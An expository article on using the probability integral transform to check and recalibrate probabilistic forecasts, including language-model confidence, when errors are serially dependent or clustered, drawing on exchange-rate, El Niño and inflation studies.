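# Recalibrating the stated confidence of language models with the probability integral transform when their errors are serially dependent

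## What calibration, the probability integral transform and serial dependence mean

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for something unknown, rather than a single best guess. Weather services issue such forecasts for wind and rain, and the Bank of England issues them for inflation. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text one small piece at a time, give probabilities too. A model may write that it is 80% sure of an answer, and it also assigns a probability to every word it writes, which anyone with sufficient access to the model can read. These probabilities are often too high, and an error that regular can be corrected.

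The probability integral transform (PIT) is a standard tool for finding and correcting errors in stated confidence. It works best on a long record of independent cases, which is seldom available for language models. A benchmark may ask ten questions about one passage, a set of market forecasts may cover overlapping weeks, and an early mistake in a long task may cause the next one. Determining whether the PIT still works on such records requires examining the transform and the dependence separately.

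### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. According to Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a good forecaster maximises sharpness subject to calibration.

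A simulation by Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, shows why calibration and sharpness both matter. Each day the simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, and draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An expert who knows μ forecasts that second distribution. A climatological forecaster, who knows only the long-run record, forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Both forecasters' 90% intervals contain about 90% of outcomes, but the expert's forecasts are more useful because the intervals are 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's are 4.65.

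### The probability integral transform

A forecast's cumulative distribution function F gives the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below any given value. The PIT value of a case is F evaluated at the outcome. If the forecast gave a 30% chance that the wind speed would be at most 5 metres per second, and the speed is 5, the PIT value is 0.3.

When the forecast is right, PIT values are uniform on 0 to 1, and the proof takes two lines. Let F be continuous and strictly increasing, and let the outcome Y really follow F. For any u between 0 and 1, F(Y) ≤ u exactly when Y ≤ F⁻¹(u), so

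P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

A quantity that falls at or below u with probability u, for every u, is uniform. Nothing in the argument depends on the shape of F. The forecaster can issue a different distribution every day and still pool all the PIT values in one histogram. (Where F jumps, as it does when an answer can only be right or wrong, a random draw within the jump restores the result; this is the randomised PIT.)

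Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) prove in *Hierarchies of Calibration* that, for a single fixed forecast of a continuous outcome, the PIT is uniform if and only if the outcome follows the forecast. This equivalence fails when PIT values are pooled across changing forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery discuss an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's are too wide. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors nearly cancel, so the distribution of the pooled PIT values differs from uniform by at most 0.0032 and a histogram of 10,000 cases looks flat.

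Probabilistic calibration means that the probability integral transform (PIT) values are uniform over all forecasts together. Auto-calibration is stronger. It requires that, among cases with the same forecast, outcomes follow that forecast. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, show that auto-calibration implies probabilistic calibration but that the converse is false. Probabilistic calibration is still useful because it gives prediction intervals their stated coverage, but only on average over all forecasts. For example, a model's 90% intervals have the stated coverage if they contain 98% of the answers in geography and 82% in chemistry, and questions on the two subjects are equally common.

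### Reading a PIT histogram

The faults that a PIT histogram can reveal give it recognisable shapes. The tutorial *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, from the Python library `scores`, simulates these faults with the same set-up of a daily μ and 10,000 cases. The percentages below for the tutorial's forecasters follow from the normal distribution.

| Forecast, when the truth has mean μ and standard deviation 1 | Shape of histogram | PIT values below 0.1 | PIT values above 0.9 |
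|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Flat | 10% | 10% |
| Too narrow (standard deviation 0.77) | U | 16% | 16% |
| Too wide (standard deviation 1.3) | Hump | 5% | 5% |
| Too high (mean μ + 0.3) | Tilt, piled up on the left | 16% | 6% |

When forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes fall in their tails, which produces the U shape. Uniform values have mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so a mean away from 1/2 suggests bias, and a variance above 1/12 suggests that the forecasts are too narrow. However, forecasts of the right width that are too high half the time and too low the other half also produce a U, and widening them would not correct these errors.

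The table also suggests how to correct the forecasts. If 16% of past outcomes fell below the forecasts' 10% point, a forecaster can relabel that point as the 16% point in the next forecast. A recalibration map does this at every level. It is an increasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1], learned from past PIT values.

### How language models express confidence

Verbalised confidence is a probability that a language model writes down. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompt models for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". For example, GPT-3 answers the question "What is 952 − 55?" with 897 in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). If the model replied with 897 and 0.9, its verbalised confidence would be 0.9.

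Token-level confidence comes from the model's probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model splits the answer 897 into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has probability 0.36. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean instead, here 0.6, so that answers don't get lower confidence just for being long.

Token-level and verbalised confidence are not interchangeable, and token-level confidence itself depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Average token-level confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too. With the original prompt, token-level confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better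 than verbalised confidence did, but after the bare question it did so worse. The five models had at most about 9 billion parameters each. A similar shift appeared in four larger models, of up to 72 billion, but those are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the strongest systems. Even in those systems, a correction learned from confidence measured in one way probably applies only to confidence measured that way.

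For an answer that is simply right or wrong, calibration means that among answers with confidence p, a share p is correct. Three measures recur:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
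- The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened.

Lower is better for the Brier score, the log score and ECE. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9 gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.30 (with natural logarithms). Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief. ECE is not proper. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of about zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

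All of this needs little data per answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a confidence score and a judgement of correctness are enough, and that most benchmarks already provide both. However, a file with only those two columns does not record which answers belong together.

### What dependent cases are worth

Serial dependence means that outcomes or errors close together in a sequence help predict one another. Clustered outcomes are correlated because they share a source, such as a passage, an event or a run of a program. Either way, n cases provide less information than n independent ones. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give the same precision.

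The simplest serial model is the first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is r times the one before plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart then have correlation rᵏ. The variance of an average of n such values is the independent-case variance multiplied by 1 + 2r + 2r² + …, which adds up to (1+r)/(1−r) when n is large. So the effective sample size is

n(1−r)/(1+r).

At r = 0.3, 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 540 independent ones. The equivalent number falls to 333 at r = 0.5 and 53 at r = 0.9. The documentation of NCL, a programming language for climate data, gives this formula for series of at least 50 values and a more complicated one for shorter series. The formula depends on the autoregressive assumption, which the teaching page *Accounting for Autocorrelation* states explicitly. If correlations last longer than that assumption implies, the equivalent number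 of independent cases is smaller than the formula gives.

It also matters whether r is the correlation between outcomes or between PIT values, because dependent outcomes need not produce dependent PIT values. Suppose each day's temperature anomaly is 0.9 times the previous day's plus noise that is independent from day to day. If a forecaster uses the previous day's value correctly, only the noise is left to cause errors, so the PIT values are independent too. A forecaster who issues the long-run distribution every day also gets a flat histogram eventually, but the PIT values tend to stay high or low for days at a time. For forecasts one step ahead, dependence among PIT values is therefore evidence that the forecaster has left information unused. This inference can fail for forecasts further ahead, because their periods overlap. Gneiting and colleagues note that even ideal forecasts k steps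 ahead can have PIT values that depend on one another up to k−1 steps apart.

PIT values can also be dependent even when they are uncorrelated. If the errors persist in size but not in direction, the squared distances of the PIT values from 1/2 look correlated even though the values themselves do not. Checking the width of the forecasts therefore requires the correlation of those squared distances. In their study of wind forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues subtracted 1/2 from the PIT values and plotted the resulting deviations, their squares and their cubes separately.

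Clusters have their own formula. If items come in groups of m, and two items in the same group have correlation r, the variance of an average grows by the factor

1 + (m−1)r,

known as the design effect, because each item has m−1 companions that partly repeat it. Here r is the intra-class correlation, the share of all variation that lies between groups, and not a correlation between neighbours in time. With 1,000 items in 100 groups of 10 and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the effective sample size about 270. If 70% of the answers are right, the 95% interval around that figure widens from about ±2.8 percentage points to about ±5.5. Writing more questions on the same passages helps little. At r = 0.3, 100 groups can never be worth more than 333 independent items, however large the groups become.

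In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested the adjustment by simulation, with texts grouped by writer and an intra-class correlation of about 0.1. With 20 writers and about 30 texts each, a nominal 95% interval based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time. The effective sample size provided most of the correction, but the number of writers also had a separate effect, and a further allowance for having only 20 raised coverage to 94.7%.

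### Stable dependence, drift and grouping

Most checks assume data that are independent and identically distributed. Real records depart from that in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Dependence within a stable process is the mildest kind. Gneiting and colleagues prove that if the dependence between outcomes fades fast enough with distance (a condition called mixing), the PIT values still approach a uniform distribution as the record grows if and only if the forecasts are probabilistically calibrated. A histogram of the PIT values then converges to the right shape, and a recalibration map learned from them estimates the right function. The dependence mainly reduces precision. A test that treats 1,000 dependent cases as independent will mistake chance bumps in the histogram for miscalibration far too often, and a flexible map will fit those bumps.

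Drift is worse, because more data do not fix it. Suppose a model always states 0.8, but is right 70% of the time in the first half of the record and 90% of the time in the second. Over the whole record, it looks perfectly calibrated. A correction learned from the first half turns 0.8 into 0.7, which doubles the error in the second half from 10 points to 20. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) shows that, in general, the best recalibration map at any moment is the distribution function of the PIT at that moment, so the map must change when that distribution does. A similar problem arises when a language model's questions change. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one learned correction did well on data like those it was learned from, but did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities when it was learned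 on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another.

Drift can be hard to tell from strong serial dependence in a short record. Two hundred cases with r = 0.99 vary so slowly that they look like a change of regime. The distinction matters because recalibration needs a longer record if the process is stable, but a more recent one if it is drifting.

Grouping reduces precision through the design effect. It can also make a learned recalibration map look better than it will on new passages, if questions about the same passage appear in both the data used to fit the map and the data used to test it. Anglin recommends splitting by group whenever the system will meet new groups, and accepts splitting by item when it never will. Shuffling the questions doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the visible correlation between neighbours but leaves every group's shared errors in place.

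### Published work on language models

As of early December 2026, no paper seems to have combined PIT recalibration, the confidence of a language model and an allowance for serial dependence, though several include some of these. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) correct the numerical ranges that models state, using conformal prediction, which resizes ranges according to past errors. Its standard guarantee requires exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, and serial dependence breaks that condition. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) handles drift by adjusting the model when a detector signals new kinds of question, but it compares the stated confidence with the model's own true-or-false judgement, not with outcomes. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent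 Language Model Systems* (2026) corrects for dependence between models, not over time. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) uses the PIT, but to link the confidences of different models.

In the closest earlier work, *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) ranked the possible next words from most to least probable and added up the probabilities down to the word that actually came next. That sum is similar to a PIT value, and they used the distribution of past sums to correct the model's later word choices. Because words in a text are not exchangeable, they argued that the dependence fades with distance, so the loss of coverage is probably small, though hard to calculate. They also repeated the calibration with one word drawn from each sentence and reported similar results. This removes most of the dependence within sentences, but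 sentences from the same article would still share a subject.

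## Exchange rates and inflation: corrections learned from past PIT values

Economists developed PIT recalibration on series such as exchange rates and inflation, where outcomes are continuous and arrive in a fixed order. The PIT works for continuous outcomes without randomisation, so the remaining difficulties are dependence, drift and short records.

### From checking forecasts to correcting them

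In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) argued for judging a statistical method by the one-step-ahead forecasts it produces in sequence. If every forecast is the true distribution given everything the forecaster could know at the time, the PIT values are independent as well as uniform.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, gave a short proof that PIT values are independent and uniform when every forecast is right. The joint density of a series of outcomes is the product of each outcome's density given the earlier ones. Converting the outcomes to PIT values divides each factor by the forecast's density at that outcome. When every forecast is right, every ratio is 1, so the joint density of the PIT values is 1 everywhere, as it is for independent uniform values.

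A forecast's PIT values can therefore be non-uniform, serially dependent or both. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 daily returns with changing volatility and used the overall distribution of the first 4,000 as the forecast for every later day. The PIT histogram was almost flat, but the squared deviations of the PIT values were strongly correlated because the forecasts ignored the changes in volatility. A model of the S&P 500 stock index for 1979 to 1995 had the reverse problem. It tracked volatility but assumed normally distributed surprises, and its PIT values showed no visible correlation, but slightly too many outcomes fell in the middle and in the far tails of its forecasts.

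The stock-index error is easier to correct. The true density at any outcome equals the forecast density multiplied by the density of the PIT at the corresponding value. If the PIT values are independent and share one distribution, a forecaster can estimate their density from past cases and multiply the next forecast density by it.

Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1998), in *Real-Time Multivariate Density Forecast Evaluation and Calibration*, did this for half-hourly returns on the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar in 1996. They traced the basic idea to work on agricultural commodity prices by Fackler and King in 1990. Their starting forecasts were normal distributions whose variance changed every half-hour:

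new variance = λ × old variance + (1 − λ) × latest squared return.

With λ at a typical 0.95, the squared deviations of the PIT values were clearly correlated, which suggested that the variance was adapting too slowly. Lowering λ to 0.83, a value chosen using data from the first half of the year, removed most of that correlation in the second half as well. The PIT histograms were still not flat because the returns were not normal. Diebold and colleagues then used the distribution of the PIT values from January to June as a recalibration map for July to December. The histograms became much flatter, and the correlations stayed low.

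The order of these steps matters. Diebold, Hahn and Tay prove that the PIT values are independent if the forecasts have the right centre and spread in every period and only the shape of the distribution is wrong. Lowering λ brought the forecasts closer to that condition, and the map then corrected the shape. However, their evidence for improvement is visual, consisting of histograms and correlations without scores, so the size of the gain in accuracy is unknown.

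Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon brought the same correction to machine learning in 2018. They fitted an increasing step function to the PIT values of a neural network's forecasts on one calibration set and kept the function fixed afterwards. Their procedure also assumes that cases are independent.

### The best map and the most it can gain

Let F be the forecast's distribution function and f its density. Recalibration replaces F(y) with τ(F(y)), where τ is the recalibration map. By the chain rule, the new density is τ′(F(y)) f(y). If the outcome has PIT value u, the log of the density at the outcome therefore changes by

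log τ′(u).

This is the improvement in the log score. It depends on the outcome only through u, so a forecaster can choose a map from past PIT values alone, without knowing how the original forecasts were made.

Now let G be the true distribution function. The probability that the PIT is at most u is

Π(u) = G(F⁻¹(u)).

The best map is Π, the distribution function of the PIT, because it turns the forecast distribution F into the true distribution G: Π(F(y)) = G(F⁻¹(F(y))) = G(y).

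The cost of using any other map follows from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(A, B) is the average, when A is true, of the log of A's density divided by B's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Writing π for the density of the PIT, the expected gain is

∫ π log τ′ = ∫ π log π − ∫ π log(π/τ′) = KL(Π, uniform) − KL(Π, τ).

The first term measures how miscalibrated the original forecast is, which is the most any map can gain. The second measures how much is lost by using the wrong map. If a forecast is nearly calibrated, the first term is close to zero, and even a small error in estimating the map can make the forecast worse.

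*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, 2021) derives an equivalent result in terms of the entropy of the PIT distribution. Recalibration reliably improved the 27 influenza forecasters in that study, but improvement is guaranteed only on the data used to fit the recalibration map.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the true standard deviation is 2. The forecast's 90% range, from −1.64 to 1.64, extends only 0.82 true standard deviations on either side of 0, so it contains 59% of outcomes.

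With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the best map is

τ(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/2).

| Probability level in the original forecast | Value at that level | Share of outcomes below it, τ(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.64 | 20.5% |
| 25% | −0.67 | 36.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 63.2% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 79.5% |

To correct the 90% range, the forecaster needs the values of y where τ(F(y)) equals 5% and 95%. These are −3.29 and 3.29, so the corrected range is twice as wide and contains 90% of outcomes. The original forecast gave only a 0.05% probability to outcomes below the new lower end. A forecaster with 1,000 past cases would have about 50 PIT values below 0.05% and could locate the lower end fairly well. With 40 cases there would be about two, and the lower end would depend heavily on those two values.

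The gain from the best map is KL(Π, uniform) = (2² − 1)/2 − log 2 = 0.81 per forecast, in natural logarithms. The corrected forecast gives the outcome 2.2 times as much density as the original, on a geometric average. If the true standard deviation later falls to 1 and the forecaster keeps the old map, the first term of the formula drops to zero and the second becomes 0.32, so the correction now produces a loss of 0.32 per forecast.

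### Recalibration from a dependent record

The derivation concerns one period at a time, so it doesn't require PIT values from different periods to be independent. Dependence does matter, however, when the forecaster estimates τ. The PIT distribution may also vary with circumstances, and a histogram of past PIT values shows only its average across those circumstances.

Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, prove that a correction based on this average still brings forecasts closer to the truth on average, whether or not the PIT values are independent. This is probably because the gain depends on the average of log τ′(u) over all periods, which is determined by how often each value of u occurs and not by the order. But the theorem averages over the forecaster's own uncertainty about the PIT distribution. As Graziani and colleagues point out,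 it would hold even if the forecaster's estimate of that distribution were wildly wrong, in which case the real forecasts could get worse.

Graziani and colleagues estimate the PIT distribution with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to smooth curves. It gives a best estimate of the PIT density and the uncertainty around it, which the forecaster can use to predict the gain from the correction before applying it. Although the theorem does not assume independent data, fitting the Gaussian process does, so they thin the record, for example by keeping only every fifth case, to make neighbouring PIT values less alike.

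They measure the gain as winnings in a wager. On each turn, two players compare the densities their forecasts gave to the outcome, and the player with the lower density pays the other the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. The expected winnings equal the expected gain in log score, in bits. With a gain of 0.6 bits, someone betting on the corrected probabilities against odds set from the original ones would also multiply their wealth by about 1.5 per turn.

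One of their two case studies forecasts the chaotic voltage of an electronic circuit. They made 2,048 forecasts from uncorrelated starting states, each 0.8 milliseconds ahead, and the forecasts were clearly too wide. After training on 566 of them, the correction produced a nearly flat PIT histogram on the other 1,482. It gained about 0.6 bits per turn, close to the predicted amount. This case shows that the correction works, but it provides little evidence about dependence because the starting states were uncorrelated.

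The other case study is a harder test. Graziani and colleagues combined five climate models to forecast sea temperatures in the part of the Pacific used to track El Niño, up to 11 months ahead. The forecasts were too warm, and their PIT values were correlated over 15 months or more. Keeping one in 15 of the 394 monthly forecasts would have left only 26, so they kept one in five for training, which gave 64 cases, and tested the correction on the last 74 months. The correction gained between 0.2 and 0.6 bits per turn, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made.

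That is a large gain from 64 cases, but its size is uncertain. Because the 74 test months were consecutive and correlations last 15 months, the test covers only a few independent periods. The remaining correlation in the training data may also have distorted the fit. The result is still encouraging because the climate probably changed somewhat over the 27 years of training data. Graziani and colleagues suggest that a forecasting system's errors may be more stable than the climate it forecasts.

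### When the error changes over time

A fixed recalibration map cannot correct opposite errors that cancel over the record. Suppose two regimes are equally common, and PIT values fall below 0.5 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other. A map that always matched the current regime would gain 0.13 nats of log score per period.

But adapting is risky, because a map left over from the previous regime loses 0.42 per period in this example. If the map takes 10 periods to switch, adapting yields a net gain only when each regime lasts more than 42 periods.

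In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, Callum Wu and Jim Griffin of University College London compare fixed and time-varying maps. They correct pooled forecasts, which are weighted averages of several models' distributions. Such pools are often too wide, even when every model is calibrated, because the pool's variance includes the spread of the models' means. For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means of −1 and 1 has variance 2.

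They use two families of map:

- The Beta map is the distribution function of a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. When both equal 1, the map leaves the forecast unchanged. Equal values above 1 narrow a forecast that is too wide, equal values below 1 widen one that is too narrow, and unequal values can correct a bias.
- The spline map divides the range from 0 to 1 into K bins and joins smooth curves across them. It has 3K + 1 parameters and can correct a PIT histogram with several peaks, which the Beta map can't do.

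Wu and Griffin fit the static version of each map by maximising the average of log τ′(u) over all past PIT values, with a small penalty for departing from no correction, and refit it at regular intervals. After every outcome, the score-driven version moves the parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast. Part of each adjustment persists and part fades. Since nobody knows the right speed in advance, Wu and Griffin run five versions at once, from one that never moves to one that moves quickly, and give more weight to those that have done well recently.

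A score-driven map can react only after errors have appeared. The third version therefore adds a small neural network that processes the next forecast before the outcome is known. It uses eight features, including the forecast's width, asymmetry and tail length, each compared with its own history. If the pooled forecast has suddenly become much wider than usual, the network can narrow it at once. A score-driven map then corrects the remaining errors.

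*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* uses a result from game theory to guarantee calibration however the data evolve, so it needs no assumptions about how errors change. The guarantee also applies to recalibrating existing forecasts. Wu and Griffin offer no such guarantee, but their simulations show how much adaptation improves or worsens forecasts under known kinds of error.

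### What the simulations found

Wu and Griffin simulated seven kinds of miscalibration, with 20 forecasters, about 2,000 periods and ten repetitions of each. The table compares the adaptive maps with the static map of the same family for five of these kinds. A difference of 0.02 means about 2% more or less probability density at the outcome.

| Error in the pooled forecast | Score-driven minus static (spline / Beta) | Network version minus static (spline / Beta) |
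|---|---|---|
| Always too narrow | −0.018 / −0.021 | −0.022 / −0.016 |
| Always biased | −0.018 / −0.015 | −0.022 / −0.015 |
| Too wide, by varying amounts | −0.018 / −0.016 | +0.038 / +0.059 |
| Three peaks in the histogram | −0.022 / −0.012 | +0.036 / +0.005 |
| Opposite errors that nearly cancel | +0.072 / +0.091 | +0.094 / +0.118 |

When the error is constant, the static map performs best because it uses the whole record and becomes more precise as the record grows. The adaptive maps react to chance variation in recent outcomes, which makes the score-driven ones worse by 0.015 to 0.021 per period.

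The score-driven maps also did worse than the static map even when the pool's excess width varied over time. Most of the excess was persistent, and the static map had already corrected it. The rest changed before the score-driven maps could adjust. An adaptive map is therefore worth using only when the change in the error is large and lasts long enough for the map to learn it.

The last row of the table meets both conditions. The forecasters alternate between near agreement and wide disagreement, and the resulting errors largely cancel in the pooled histogram. Score-driven maps beat static ones in all ten repetitions, by 0.072 per period with the spline and 0.091 with the Beta map. The errors didn't cancel completely, so the raw forecasts still failed a standard test of uniformity every time, and the static maps gained 0.025 to 0.040 over no correction. The simulated regimes lasted 100 or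 200 periods on average, which gave the score-driven maps time to adapt.

Quick recalibration matters more when the pool changes quickly. With a pool that put almost all its weight on recent performance, the gains from the static and score-driven maps in this last scenario fell to around zero. The network still gained about 0.065 per period with the spline and 0.045 with the Beta map. The simulation favours the network, though, because it makes the shape of a forecast a reliable clue to its error.

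The type of map can matter as much as how quickly it adapts. When the PIT histogram had two or three peaks, no Beta map passed any of the four uniformity tests, while the static spline passed most. The Beta maps did better when the forecasts were too narrow, probably because they can place more probability at the extremes.

### Exchange rates: little to correct

Wu and Griffin then forecast monthly changes in nine currencies against the US dollar, using data from 1990 to 2020 and a pool of 32 models. The raw pool was already close to calibrated. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of the PIT values and a uniform distribution, did not reject uniformity for any of the currencies.

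None of the six correction methods significantly improved the log score for any currency at the 5% level, and some made it significantly worse. The static spline lost about 0.04 per month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar. The formula for the gain predicts this, since correcting a forecast that is already almost calibrated gains too little to offset the penalty for a badly estimated map. The yen came closest to an exception. Its raw pool passed only two of six calibration tests, every method raised that to five, and most methods improved its log score slightly.

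The results were better for Bayesian predictive synthesis, which combines the same models in another way and learns their biases as it goes. Its nominal 90% ranges were too wide, containing 92% to 96% of outcomes. The adaptive Beta maps improved the log score by 0.04 to 0.05 per month for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen. The El Niño correction gained 0.14 to 0.42 in the same units.

With nine currencies and six methods, a few significant results would appear by chance, and currencies measured against the same dollar tend to move together. The pattern is more persuasive than any single result, because the three currencies that gained from recalibration were also those whose forecasts were the most miscalibrated.

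### US inflation: a flat histogram with dependence left in it

The inflation forecasts needed more correction. Wu and Griffin pooled four models of quarterly US inflation, using data from 1961 to 2014. They built 12 versions of the pool, which differed in how quickly past performance lost influence on the models' weights. All 12 predicted too much inflation, so few PIT values were above 0.8, and all 12 failed three of the four tests of uniformity.

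After correction with any of the six methods, every version passed all four tests. The gains in accuracy were smaller and less consistent. In the version Wu and Griffin report in detail, the static Beta map improved the log score by 0.032 per quarter and the score-driven Beta map improved it by 0.026. The static spline worsened it by 0.045, probably because it had 13 parameters to estimate from at most 150 PIT values. None of these three differences was statistically significant.

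The ranges did improve significantly. The interval score is the width of a range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower is better. The score-driven Beta map reduced this score by about 9% for 95% ranges.

The static maps also lost their advantage over a shorter evaluation period of 100 quarters. The static spline significantly worsened the log scores of both the pool and the Bayesian synthesis, and the static Beta map significantly worsened the score of the synthesis. These scores worsened by 0.07 to 0.13 per quarter, while those of the score-driven maps stayed within about 0.015 of the raw forecasts. The difference could come from a change in the error or from noise in a short record, and about 40 years of quarterly forecasts are too few to tell which.

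The PIT values were not independent, either before or after correction. The Ljung–Box test checks whether correlations between values one to four periods apart are jointly larger than chance would produce. It rejected independence for all 12 raw pools and after every correction. This also weakens the evidence of miscalibration in the raw pools, because the usual tests of uniformity assume independent PIT values. (Some tests allow for dependence.)

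A fixed recalibration map was very unlikely to remove the serial dependence, because the map is increasing and so preserves the order of the PIT values. If high values tend to follow high values before the correction, they still do afterwards. The histogram can become flat even while the forecasts still miss in the same direction for several quarters.

An adaptive map can even create dependence. Suppose the PIT values are already independent and uniform, so they need no correction, but a forecaster applies the map τ(u) = uᵃ, with a = 1.2 after a PIT value above one half and a = 1/1.2 after one below it. The next corrected PIT value then averages 0.45 after a high value and 0.55 after a low one. Overall, the corrected values are still almost uniform, with a distribution function of 0.105 at 0.1, 0.498 at one half and 0.899 at 0.9. A histogram would hardly show a problem, even though each value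 now helps predict the next.

Wu and Griffin found this effect in their simulations. In one scenario with randomly changing regimes, the raw forecasts passed the Ljung–Box test for an average of 7.1 of the 12 versions of the pool. After correction with the adaptive Beta maps, none passed. The adaptive splines reduced the number of passes less, and the static maps left it almost unchanged. The adaptive Beta maps made the PIT values uniform in most versions, so someone who checked only the histogram would have judged the correction a success.

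Wu and Griffin suggest, but have not tested, adding recent PIT values to the network's input features so that the map can respond to a run of errors in the same direction. Their method also assumes that each outcome is known before the next forecast. For forecasts several steps ahead, outcomes would arrive later, so the map would react to changes even later.

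## Monthly inflation forecasts: testing calibration when PIT values are dependent

Central banks forecast inflation many months ahead and issue new forecasts before they know how the earlier ones turned out. The periods covered by these forecasts overlap, so even an ideal forecaster's PIT values depend on one another. A calibration test must allow for this unavoidable dependence but still detect when forecasters ignored information they had.

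### What overlap does to an ordinary test

*Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments* (Knüppel, 2011) gives the example of an inflation forecast made in January for July and another made in February for August. If inflation in July turns out much higher than forecast, inflation in August probably will too. The February forecaster could not have learned from the July error, because it had not happened yet.

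The size of the effect is easy to calculate if inflation follows a random walk, in which each month's rate is the previous month's plus an independent, normally distributed shock. The error of a 12-month forecast is then the sum of 12 shocks, and two forecasts made a month apart share 11 of them. Errors k months apart have correlation 1 − k/12, which reaches zero at 12 months. These correlations multiply the variance of the average error by

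1 + 2(11/12 + 10/12 + … + 1/12) = 12.

The factor is about 11.7 for PIT values, so the average of 460 monthly values is only about as precise as the average of 39 independent ones.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test doesn't allow for this dependence. With 460 values, it rejects uniformity at the 5% level if the largest gap between their distribution and a uniform one exceeds 0.063. In the random-walk example, the share of PIT values below one half has a standard deviation of 0.069 even when every forecast is ideal, so the gap at that one point exceeds 0.063 about 36% of the time. The test would reject an ideal forecaster in more than a third of records instead of the intended 5%. A longer record doesn't help, because the threshold and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate.

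### When dependence counts against a forecaster

Forecasts one step ahead don't overlap, so Diebold and colleagues treated independence as part of what a correct forecast requires. A test that Berkowitz proposed in 2001 checks for it directly. As Knüppel describes it, the test converts each PIT value u to z = Φ⁻¹(u), which has a standard normal distribution if the forecasts are calibrated, and then fits

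zₜ = μ + ρzₜ₋₁ + noise.

The test rejects the forecasts if the mean of z is too far from 0, its variance too far from 1, or ρ too far from 0. Mitchell and Wallis call one-step forecasts completely calibrated when their PIT values are both uniform and independent.

At longer horizons, a positive ρ is no longer evidence of a mistake, so many economists drop the condition on ρ and test only the mean and variance. Knüppel objects that this test still assumes that correlations fade gradually, as in an autoregressive series, whereas the correlations from overlap stop after h−1 steps for forecasts h steps ahead. As a result, the test's error rates are wrong even in very large samples. He also found that several studies reported p-values from tests that assume independence, and he considered it unclear what those p-values meant.

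Some dependence at longer horizons still indicates a flaw in the forecasts. If 12-month forecasts use all the relevant information, PIT values at least 12 months apart should be independent. Economists could test for this independence, but according to Knüppel they apparently never do. Most tests at longer horizons check only whether the PIT values are uniform.

### Tests that allow for dependence

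Knüppel's own test compares averages of the PIT values with what a uniform distribution implies. He rescales each value to y = √12(u − ½), so that under calibration the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ should be 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. For the first of these, the test statistic is

n × (average of y)² / long-run variance.

The long-run variance is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between values one step apart, two steps apart and so on. If the forecasts are calibrated, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

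Suppose the 460 PIT values from the random-walk example average 0.55. A test that assumes independence gives a p-value of 0.0002, which looks like clear evidence of bias. With the correct long-run variance, the p-value is 0.28.

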